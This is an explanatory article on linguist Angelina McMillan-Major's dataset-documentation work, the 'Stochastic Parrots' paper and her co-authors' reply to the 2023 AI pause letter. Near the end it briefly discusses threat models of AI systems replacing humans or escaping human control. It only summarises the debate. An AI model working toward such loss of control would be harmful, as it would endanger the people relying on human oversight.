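# Angelina McMillan-Major: Dataset Documentation, "Stochastic Parrots" and the AI Pause Letter

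## Who is Angelina McMillan-Major, and what are the data statements she helped develop?

Angelina McMillan-Major is an American computational linguist who works on dataset documentation, which is written to explain what a dataset contains, who produced it, how they collected it and what uses it suits. Outside her field she is known mainly for co-writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a critique of ever larger language models, and a March 2023 statement rejecting a call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pause training of the most powerful AI systems. Most of her own research concerns the people whose speech, signing and writing become data.

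McMillan-Major earned a bachelor's degree in linguistics from the University of Washington in 2015 and went through its master's programme in computational linguistics in 2016–17. From 2015 to 2018 she also worked on at least five annotation projects as a contractor for Appen, a company that supplies labelled data. Her early research was on interlinear glossed text, a format that places a piece-by-piece analysis and then a translation beneath each sentence, and her 2020 conference paper was about generating the analysis automatically. In September 2017 she joined the staff of the university's Language Learning Center, where she managed media databases, taught people to use equipment and software, and built online courses. She completed her doctorate in 2023 under the linguist Emily Bender, who also co-wrote both joint texts. Public sources do not make clear where she works in 2026.

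### Why undocumented language data causes trouble

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Its training data, the text or other material it learns from, largely determines which kinds of language it handles well. But someone who did not collect the data, and only downloads a file labelled "English", may have no way of telling whose English it is.

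In 2018, Bender and Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the same university, described a hypothetical case that McMillan-Major (2023) retells in her dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design*. A company builds a medical system that tags social media posts. Unknown to the developers, one component was trained only on American and British English. A region with its own variety of English adopts the system, which performs poorly there. Because nobody documented the component's training data, finding the cause takes a long investigation, during which the system interferes with local healthcare.

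If people in the region had spoken a different language, somebody would probably have noticed the mismatch before buying, but the shared name "English" hid it. Friedman had earlier called this kind of failure emergent bias, meaning unfair discrimination that appears when people use a system with a population other than the one its designers had in mind. She and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished it from bias that a system takes over from existing institutions and attitudes, and from bias caused by technical constraints. A better algorithm does not obviously help with emergent bias, but a buyer who could read a line about where the training text came from would at least have had a warning.

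### The 2018 schema

Bender and Friedman's remedy was the data statement, a form of documentation for language datasets. They define it as a characterization of a dataset that lets developers and users judge how far experimental results might generalize, where software might suitably be used, and what biases a system built on the data might carry. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a short summary of the proposal, lists protecting companies from public scrutiny as a benefit alongside the scientific and ethical ones.

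The 2018 version has a fixed list of nine headings. The writer first explains why the texts were chosen (the curation rationale), then names the language variety, which should be more specific than "English". Two headings cover the demographics of the speakers and of the annotators, who labeled the data. Three more cover the situation in which the language was produced, the characteristics of the texts, and the quality of any recording. The last two are a heading for anything else and an appendix on older datasets included in the new one. Papers that refer to the dataset can use a short form that summarizes the statement.

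Distinguishing between speakers and annotators matters because a system can misjudge a dialect for different reasons. The texts may contain none of it, or the annotators may have misread it, and these problems need different fixes.

Bender and Friedman developed the schema with value sensitive design, a method for identifying the people a technology affects and building their values into it. Its practitioners combine conceptual investigations, in which they think through whose values are at stake, with empirical ones, in which they question or observe people, and technical ones, in which they examine or alter the technology itself. They count as stakeholders both the people who use a technology and those who are affected by it without using it. The medical tagger is an example of one of their tools, the value scenario, which is a short invented story about a technology in wide use, written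 to bring out conflicts.

In another, less favorable to the proposal, academic conferences make data statements compulsory. Researchers from regions with little training in the new standard find it harder to publish, and others copy the statements of existing datasets to avoid building new ones. The two had so far tried the schema on only two datasets, one of English tweets and one of video interviews in English and French. They concluded that someone should study how a wider range of practitioners managed with it before anyone made it compulsory.

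### How Version 2 came about

McMillan-Major joined the work at this point. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) explains that the revision had two steps, a workshop with practitioners and then a comparison with a rival format.

The workshop was part of the 2020 Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), which was cancelled because of the pandemic, so the three ran it over Zoom in two-hour daily sessions on 11–13 May. McMillan-Major counts 38 participants from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets. Just over half of the datasets were in varieties of English. The rest included Basque, Javanese and Yoruba, and the material ranged from tweets to proverbs. Participants worked in small groups, where one person wrote the data statement for their own dataset while another interviewed them about it. The groups then reviewed each other's drafts. The interviewing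 was itself useful, because an outsider asks about things that the dataset's maker no longer notices.

Two members of the team then searched the worksheets for places where the 2018 headings had misled people. Participants kept putting introductory material in the curation rationale because it came first, so the revised schema places a header and an executive summary before it. People with translated texts had to describe two languages under a heading meant for one. Others used "recording quality", which Bender and Friedman had meant for audio and video equipment, to report errors in scanned text or dead links, so the team broadened the element and renamed it "capture quality".

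For the second step, the team chose datasheets for datasets, a format proposed in 2018 by Timnit Gebru, later a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and her colleagues. Gebru's group modelled the format on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Datasheets came from a large technology company and consist of questions about any kind of dataset, whereas data statements came from a university and cover only language data. The team took the datasheet questions one at a time and looked for the matching part of their draft.

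The workshop led the team to add seven elements, including limitations, metadata, ethical review and a glossary, and to merge two old ones, bringing the total to 15. The comparison with datasheets led to five amendments to the descriptions of elements, such as a prompt for a permanent identifier. Version 2 also gives a reason for every element and lists 16 general best practices and 47 for particular elements. Some participants wanted software to generate the statements. The team declined because it believed that writing a good statement requires thinking about the data, and that automation distances the writer from the data.

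This is decent evidence about whether people can write data statements, but it doesn't show whether people who read them build fairer systems, which the three authors list among their open questions. Nearly all the participants were specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the engineering of software that handles human language, and the people whose language fills the datasets did not take part.

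### What communities ask of researchers

McMillan-Major's dissertation considers Indigenous communities and communities that use signed languages. Researchers have a long history of taking data from both and giving little back. In a statement of her position, she describes herself as a hearing linguist of Chippewa-Cree and white European descent and says she does not presume to represent any of the communities.

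She began with published documents rather than interviews. Many communities have already stated what they expect, either in ethical guidelines for researchers or in licences that set the terms for using a particular dataset, and she treated both as evidence of what their authors value. She got the idea of including licences from the Kaitiakitanga License of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation. She took guidelines mainly from lists that earlier researchers had compiled, and looked for licences in five language archives, starting with 50 randomly chosen collections in each. She narrowed more than 400 documents down to 71 candidates.

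From these she aimed to select five English-language documents for each of six world regions, four written by communities and one by a research or government body. Each set needed at least one guideline, one licence and one document about a signed language. She found no guidelines for Asia and no suitable documents on signed languages for the Americas, so she filled those three places with international texts on work with signing communities. She then added the policies of the five archives to these 30 documents.

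She then labelled every sentence with the value it reflected. She started with the code of ethics of the International Society of Ethnobiology, whose members study how peoples use and understand plants and animals. She tried its 18 principles on half of the documents, found that they fitted licences and signing communities poorly in places, and revised them. The final manual has 20 labels, including two new ones, "diversity and representation" and "ownership and permission". A further label, "none", was for sentences that expressed no value, and she applied it to 38.8 percent of the 3,355 sentences. The table lists the most common of the other labels.

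| Documents | Most frequent values, as a share of all sentences in the group |
|---|---|
| All 35 | Supporting community research 5.9%; prior rights and responsibilities 5.8%; reciprocity 5.3% |
| Signed languages | Diligence 12.1%; acknowledgement and credit 8.8%; diversity and representation 8.1% |
| Spoken languages | Supporting community research 6.6%; reciprocity 6.4%; prior rights and responsibilities 6.3% |
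| Guidelines | Supporting community research 9.4%; reciprocity 7.3%; collaboration 6.2% |
| Licences | Acknowledgement and credit 10.6%; ownership and permission 7.2%; prior rights and responsibilities 6.8% |

"Supporting community research" means helping a community do its own research, with training and equipment where needed. "Prior rights" are those a community already holds over its land and knowledge. "Diligence" is the duty to learn about a place, its customs and its language before starting work there. McMillan-Major thinks diligence ranks first among signing communities because they still have to insist that researchers of a signed language be able to sign.

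The overall ranking is fragile because only 22 sentences separate the first value from the third, and 107 of the 199 sentences about supporting community research come from the North American group.

There is also the question of whether another reader would have applied the labels in the same way. Bender independently coded four of the 35 documents, and the two compared results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

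κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.37, or 0.31 without the "none" label. In those four documents, Bender never used "prior rights and responsibilities", the second most common label in the overall table, and six times she chose "ownership and permission" where McMillan-Major had chosen prior rights. McMillan-Major calls the agreement relatively low and attributes it to the source of the labels. The ethnobiologists wrote principles that support one another, but a coding scheme needs mutually exclusive categories. Merging the two pairs of labels that the coders most often confused raises kappa only to 0.41.

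Comparisons between groups of documents may be somewhat more reliable, because one consistent reader made all of them. The most telling comparison is of reciprocity, the principle that a community should share in the benefits of research about it. Reciprocity is the most frequent value in the documents that communities wrote, but the tenth most frequent in those by research and government bodies.

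Besides counting labels, McMillan-Major read across them for the values behind the recommendations and settled on ten: self-determination, recognition, respect, honesty, reciprocity, responsibility, privacy, accountability, awareness and justice. As a label, self-determination accounts for only 1.7 percent of sentences, but on her reading more than half of the documents recommend practices that support it. A community that sets up its own review board, for example, is exercising self-determination even if it doesn't use the word. This reading mattered more than the percentages for the design work that followed, so the low kappa is less of a problem there.

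### C3DAR: planning a dataset before it exists

That design work produced a toolkit, which McMillan-Major (2023) published in August of that year as *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources (C3DAR)*, pronounced "cedar". It has 17 elements, and a language community and a group of researchers fill them in together with a future dataset in mind. A Version 2 data statement describes a dataset that somebody has already made. By then the speakers have spoken and the licence is usually settled, and a careful writer can record a bad decision but hardly undo it. (At its worst the delay ends in what "Stochastic Parrots" calls documentation debt, where datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards.)

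McMillan-Major adapted Version 2 into the toolkit in three passes. In the first, she mostly changed the tense. "Why was this dataset created?" became a question about the dataset's intended purpose, and instructions about data that "was" collected now covered data that would be collected. In the second, she returned to the parts of datasheets that the team had earlier set aside as too forward-looking and turned them into two new elements, bringing the total from 15 to 17. Under "distribution", the partners agree who will get the data and on what terms. Under "maintenance", they agree who will look after it, correct it and answer questions about it.

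In the third pass she applied what she had learned from the guidelines and licences. She changed "speaker demographic" to "language user demographic", because linguists' habit of calling all language users "speakers" excludes signers. She added a question to the curation rationale about how the dataset will support the community's goals. A new best practice includes a warning that blurring a signer's face in video protects the person but may destroy part of the message, because facial expression carries linguistic information in signed languages. Another is to have a procedure for removing data on request.

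Some of the advice in the documents did not fit under any heading because it concerned how people should treat each other while they work. McMillan-Major gathered it into 12 best practices for collaboration and named the source documents for many of them. The advice to allow for a community's own decision-making timetable comes from a protocol of the Coeur d'Alene Tribe and the University of Idaho. The World Federation of the Deaf advised that a project should be open about why it recruited one community member and not another. The advice to decide early whether anyone may sell products made from the data is based on a set of agreements among communities in Peru. Another practice is to have the community help design the consent procedure.

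She illustrates the toolkit with a value scenario about language reclamation, a community's effort to bring its language back into use. An Indigenous community in the United States wants teaching materials. A nearby university archive holds documents in the language that nobody has digitised or translated, and the archivist suggests planning the work with C3DAR. The archivist assumes that the results will go online under an open licence, as in many earlier projects. When the partners reach the distribution element, the community's representatives refuse because some of the material is for community members only. The partners therefore design a system of restricted access before scanning anything.

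The rest goes smoothly. Community members draft the translations, and an elder helps with the final edit. The university agrees to return the original documents, and in exchange, researchers approved by the community may study the unrestricted part of the digital collection. The citation credits the community members and the archivist equally.

An ordinary data statement, written at the end, would also have had a line for the licence, but it would have accurately recorded the archivist's assumption only after the restricted material had gone online. The archivist in the story means no harm and is following a practice that many researchers consider generous. The outcome changes only because the question comes up while it is still easy to say no.

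The good outcome is unsurprising because McMillan-Major invented the case. She also invented two cases with different outcomes. In one, a deaf software developer and a linguist plan a collection of American Sign Language videos for a kitchen assistant. While filling in the toolkit, they decide that the privacy risk is too great, so they drop the dataset and let each user train the device at home. In the other, a university makes C3DAR compulsory for ethics approval and adds software that fills in much of it automatically. A research team and its community partners complete the form without having the conversations she designed it for. The team gets its approval quickly and wants to start, but the community wants several more weeks to discuss what it will gain, and the project collapses.

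McMillan-Major's dissertation does not include a trial of the toolkit. She proposed one in which researchers who belong to the communities would use the toolkit and report back, but she got only as far as preliminary discussions with a few of them. She acknowledges the irony of developing a toolkit for collaboration largely on her own, which she did for lack of time. The toolkit is also in written English, and she leaves open what documentation might look like for a community that prefers video or speech.

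### Version 3

In November 2024, McMillan-Major and Bender published a third version of the schema, which combined the data statement with the planning toolkit. Bender announced it as building on the dissertation. The new guide is for both writing data statements and planning data collection, so data statements now cover the forward-looking questions that the Version 2 team had ruled out of scope. Friedman is not an author this time, but in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), McMillan-Major and Bender thank her for encouraging them to be "patient and methodical".

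## What does "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argue, and how have its claims held up?

Three years earlier, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) had brought the idea that people should plan documentation before they collect data to a much larger audience. McMillan-Major wrote the paper with six other researchers while she was a doctoral student in Seattle. They asked whether language models can be too big, and worried about what the models cost, whose language they were trained on, research effort spent on the wrong tests, and fluent text that nobody takes responsibility for.

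### How the paper came out

The paper began as a private Twitter conversation between Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, according to Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). Four more Google researchers, Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, then joined. The seven co-authors pooled what they knew to meet a conference deadline on 7 October 2020. They wrote a survey and position paper, with no new data or experiments.

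In late November Google asked Gebru either to retract the paper or to remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked what the company objected to, and on 2 December, in Bender's account, Google fired her. But Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had declined to meet them and accepted her resignation. He also said that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when internal review needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models. Both sides agree that someone at Google approved the paper for submission, but Dean complained that the approval came before the reviewers had finished.

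Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. According to Bender's slides, Mitchell had been documenting the company's treatment of Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files and colleagues' private data out of the company.

The published paper lists four authors. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and the other three Google researchers are not listed. Only Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google, while Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington throughout. Some press accounts wrongly say that Google forced out all four.

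### What the models cost

The best-known number in the paper is a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing a translation model with neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs to find a good one, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also estimated that using this search to improve English-to-German translation by 0.1 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, cost about $150,000 in computing.

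Bender and colleagues cared most about who bears the environmental harm from ever larger English models. They asked whether it was fair for that harm to fall on people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, or on the 800,000 people in Sudan hit by floods, when nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

The 284-tonne figure turned out to be far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated emissions for the search as Google had actually run it, on its own chips and in its own data centre, and got a figure 88 times lower. Dean co-wrote the paper, and the calculation supported the objection he had made in his email. Google had an interest in the result, but it also had data that Strubell's team lacked.

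| What the developers did | Estimated emissions, tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Architecture search, Strubell's estimate | 284 |
| The same search, recalculated by Patterson and colleagues | 3.2 |
| One ordinary training run of the original translation model, average US data centre | 0.14 |
| Training T5, a Google language model | 47 |
| Training Meena, a Google chatbot | 96 |

The correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took energy equal to about 0.012 percent of the 10.8 terawatt-hours Microsoft used in 2020. At the average American emission rate of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that comes to roughly 550 tonnes. So one real training run of GPT-3, a model the 2021 paper discusses at length, emitted about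 twice the discredited figure.

Size alone doesn't reliably predict emissions, though. Google's GLaM has seven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, but training it emitted about a fourteenth as much, because it uses only some of its parameters at a time and was trained on newer chips and a cleaner grid. In a comparison of two image generators in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), however, the one with 12 billion parameters emitted over seventeen times as much as the one with 1.3 billion.

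In 2022 Patterson and colleagues also predicted that the footprint of training would shrink over the decade if everyone adopted the best practices. They had measured Google's electricity use for one week in each of three years, all before ChatGPT, so the forecast is a weak guide to 2026. It also covers only training, and running a popular model can take more energy than training it, as the 2021 paper had noted. These numbers are also hard to compare. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the field, found no single accepted way to estimate them. Patterson's team joined the call for developers to publish their energy use, as Bender and her co-authors had wanted.

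### How a forum page drops out of the data

The paper's second argument is that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. A page from a small forum run by LGBTQ people would show a language model how they talk about themselves.

Web text comes from people who are online, and they are disproportionately young and from richer countries. Some writers may have set up their own forums because larger sites treated them badly. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a study that documents cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them.

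Then a crawler, the software that collects web pages, has to find it. Crawlers follow links, and small community sites have few links pointing to them. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training pages from links that people had posted on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, it started from a much wider crawl, trained a filter to keep the pages most like that earlier collection, and added Wikipedia and books. Women and girls make up between 8.8 and 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors.

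A page that gets that far may still be removed by a word filter. One of the filters Google used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus discarded any page containing even one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. The paper's example is "twink", slang for a slim young gay man. If a forum member uses the word about himself, the filter discards the whole page, including any replies.

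Bender and colleagues asserted this last loss without measuring it. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, including Mitchell, measured it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and confirmed the claim. The word list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

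A model trained on old text also keeps old ways of describing people, which the paper calls "value-lock". Its example is the Black Lives Matter movement, during which Wikipedia's editors wrote more about shootings of Black people and revised articles on earlier ones. A model trained before those revisions would have learned the earlier framing, and retraining it is expensive.

All this would be easier to correct if someone had recorded what each step removed. Usually nobody did, which is how documentation debt builds up. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover. It suggests data statements, among other formats. The paper doesn't list who wrote each part, but the part on documentation is the closest to McMillan-Major's own research.

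The study by Dodge's group both supports and weakens the idea. A small team described an enormous dataset after the fact, mostly with software. They could do this because Google had published the method for making it, whereas OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data. Secrecy may therefore be a bigger obstacle to documentation than size.

Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist at Bar-Ilan University, had argued more generally that the paper was wrong to focus on size. In *A Criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (2021), he pointed out that a small model trained on the same kind of text would pick up the same stereotypes. That seems right, and it makes the subtitle of "Stochastic Parrots", "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", somewhat misleading. But some risks do grow with size. For example, memorised personal information is easier to extract from larger models.

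Goldberg also objected that the paper took one-sided political positions without presenting them as such. He argued that a reasonable person might want a language model to reflect how people actually use language, not how they ought to use it. The paper never really engages with that view, and it should have. But the view doesn't justify the word list, because real people wrote the forum page, so it belongs in the data by Goldberg's standard too.

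### Tests that a system can pass on form alone

By 2021 language models were breaking records on tests meant to measure understanding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reports that about 26 percent of the papers its authors sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, an influential 2018 Google model. They feared that researchers were putting their effort into beating tests that a system could pass without understanding anything, and neglecting methods that might work for languages without terabytes of text.

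"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had some good evidence. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test that gives a system an argument and two further statements, only one of which makes the argument work. BERT chose correctly 77 percent of the time, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao noticed that the right answer tended to contain words like "not". They added a mirror image of every question, with the claim negated and the right and wrong answers swapped, so that those words no longer helped identify the right answer. BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance.

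The authors also relied on a more ambitious argument, that no amount of text could be enough. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made it the year before in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things outside language that people use expressions to convey. Each member of M pairs an expression e with an intent i that it can evoke. To understand someone is to get from e to i. A system trained only on text sees a vast number of expressions and no intents, so on this view it has nothing to learn the pairing from.

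Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander meets a bear, has only some sticks to hand, and asks for help. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus would have nothing useful to send, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

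### Text that nobody stands behind

Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities about how they combine, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution.) Readers supply the meaning by imagining somebody who means something by the words, even when nobody is there.

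Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's Arabic post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so readers couldn't tell from the text that it was wrong. The authors expected similar trouble from generated text. Extremists might fill a message board with invented sympathisers to make a recruit feel less alone. Stereotypes in generated text might spread to readers, and then to later models when developers trained them on that text.

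In late 2020 much of this was speculative. Developers mostly used language models as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers, where a human speaker is the source of the message. In an interview for *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that the authors had felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. But it was a good prediction. Two years after they wrote it, ChatGPT had millions of people reading generated text.

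The paper's omissions include the workers whom companies pay to read and label abusive material so that models will avoid it. *Stochastic Parrots Day*, DAIR's page about a March 2023 event where the listed authors looked back on the paper, includes the exploitation of those workers among the harms that have followed. DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google.

Most of the paper's recommendations concern what researchers should do before they build anything. Researchers should estimate the energy and money a project will take, choose data deliberately, and use value sensitive design to work out who might be harmed. They should hold a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the cause. The authors also suggested watermarking generated text so that software could detect it, and urged particular caution about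 systems that imitate people.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" spends one paragraph on whether moving away from larger models would hurt anyone. It considers deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who benefit from automatic captions, and replies that larger language models might not be the only way to improve captioning. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the management scholar Michael Lissack accused the paper of listing harms as if benefits did not matter, and of passing off advocacy as research. Bender calls it a position paper in her slides, so the second charge is only about labelling. The first is fairer, because a paper that asks people to weigh risks against benefits should have tried harder to estimate the benefits, which have since become much larger.

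### Does the description still fit?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* claims that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it settled on possible rhymes before it began the line.

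The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it covers one model. Still, "haphazardly" is the wrong word for a system that identifies Texas as a step towards answering "Austin". The claim about world models is also hard to defend without narrowing it considerably. Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic sentence-by-sentence reading of the definition, narrows it to the claim that a model reflects how people speak about the world, not the state of the world itself. But how people speak about the world also carries information about its state, which is why someone could draw a usable map entirely from travellers' reports.

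The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, is a harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer checks also confirmed it.

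Bender has said more than once that when a model's output is correct, this is "just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said this and compared using a model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. The proof refutes her claim, at least for mathematics. A system that got each line right 999,999 times in a million, independently, would have about one chance in 24 million of getting through all 17 million lines without a mistake. A model working with Lean can see that a step has failed and try again, but retrying only works if the attempts are much better than random, and they have to stay that way throughout a very long proof.

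The proof is weaker evidence about meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. They allowed in 2020 that a learner might partly learn the meaning of computer code if its data included tests pairing inputs with outputs and its developers had equipped it to interpret them. They counted this as partial grounding, which goes beyond form alone. A proof checker's verdicts are a much richer signal of the same kind, and developers now train models on problems with checkable answers and on people's ratings as well as on text. A defender can therefore keep the 2020 argument intact by saying that these models no longer learn from form alone, but then the argument no longer applies to the leading models of 2026.

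Bender also defended the phrase in the interview, saying that calling a language model a stochastic parrot is "just a description" and that the phrase is better understood through the verb "to parrot" than through the bird. In a May 2026 essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she answered critics by again calling the phrase a description, not a hypothesis. She was speaking for herself in the essay, not for McMillan-Major.

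The description is accurate about how developers trained GPT-3, using strings of text and nothing else. But it also includes claims about how the systems work, and those could be wrong. Anthropic's researchers examined that question. The description also can't support the remark about chance, which is a claim about performance. Even some people who like the paper have become more careful with the phrase. In *on flocks*, another of his essays, Salvaggio is more reluctant to apply it to agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks over many steps.

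He prefers to read the phrase as describing fluent text produced with "no informed intention" and no accountability, and the new evidence hardly affects the point about accountability. Alpöge put his name to the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can check it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually has no named person responsible for the answer and no similar check to rely on.

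## Why did she and her co-authors reject the AI pause letter?

In March 2023 an open letter asked for a halt to the most ambitious AI training and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Within days the paper's four listed authors, McMillan-Major, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, published a reply, the second text they had signed together. They agreed with several of the letter's proposals but objected to most of its reasons. Responsibility for what machines produce was also a main concern of the reply.

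### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

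Some of the risks the letter described were fairly ordinary, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Others were about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatories, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The letter's first sentence states that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works alphabetically, so "Stochastic Parrots" comes first, just above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence."

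By that standard, the citation was a mistake. The 2021 paper is about harm from systems that its authors believe do not understand language at all. A reader can agree with the paper about every risk it describes and still reject the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", as its authors did.

### The reply

The four responded on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. It opens with a summary that attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations deploying it. The rest of the argument depends on this claim. If companies cause the harm, then anything that shifts blame to the machine helps the companies.

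Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) think that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make AI systems sound more capable than they are, and that readers who imagine a sentient being behind the text trust it too easily. They think such phrases also imply that the software has agency, so people forget to ask who built it.

They blame longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, for the letter's focus. They call it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do, and they associate the Future of Life Institute with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. In their account, the letter addresses none of these present harms:

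- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for products that profit a few organisations;
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem;
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

They therefore want regulation that forces companies to be open. It should ensure that people can always tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also want companies to answer for what their products generate, and the people most affected to have a say. The statement's examples of these people include migrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

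McMillan-Major and her co-authors agree with some of the letter's recommendations, and give as an example provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real media from synthetic. They also agree that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions, but add that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't either. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. The headline of Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* also included the word "fearmongering".

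The letter mentions propaganda, asks for ways to identify synthetic media, and objects to leaving decisions to unelected executives, so the claim that it addresses none of the three harms is too strong. But it does not mention the workers who label data or the people whose writing and pictures were used to train the models.

The pause would not have helped these workers either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the halt would not cover systems already on the market. Someone paid to read abusive chatbot output would have had the same job throughout the pause. This seems a better objection than the one about ideology, and McMillan-Major and her co-authors could have given it more emphasis.

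They never argue that a pause would do damage, though. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* summed up their case with a passage near the end, where they deny that the race towards larger systems is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Someone who questions the race itself on those grounds could reasonably have welcomed a six-month pause.

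### Who takes the blame, and why motives settle little

The worry about misplaced responsibility has some support in the institute's own writing. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments that followed on 12 April, lists who might be at fault for a harmful decision, including the developer, the deployer, the owner, the user "or the AI system itself". The four had complained about this habit of treating an AI system as something that could be responsible. A few lines later, however, the brief recommends making developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, which means that an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

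The attack on longtermism is weaker. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had helped create the problem. According to Torres, they promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's salvation, billionaires believed them, and companies started building it. That may be true, but people who helped create a danger can still be right about it. The case for caution also doesn't depend on caring about trillions of future people. If humans lost control of a powerful system within a few decades, many of the victims would be people alive today.

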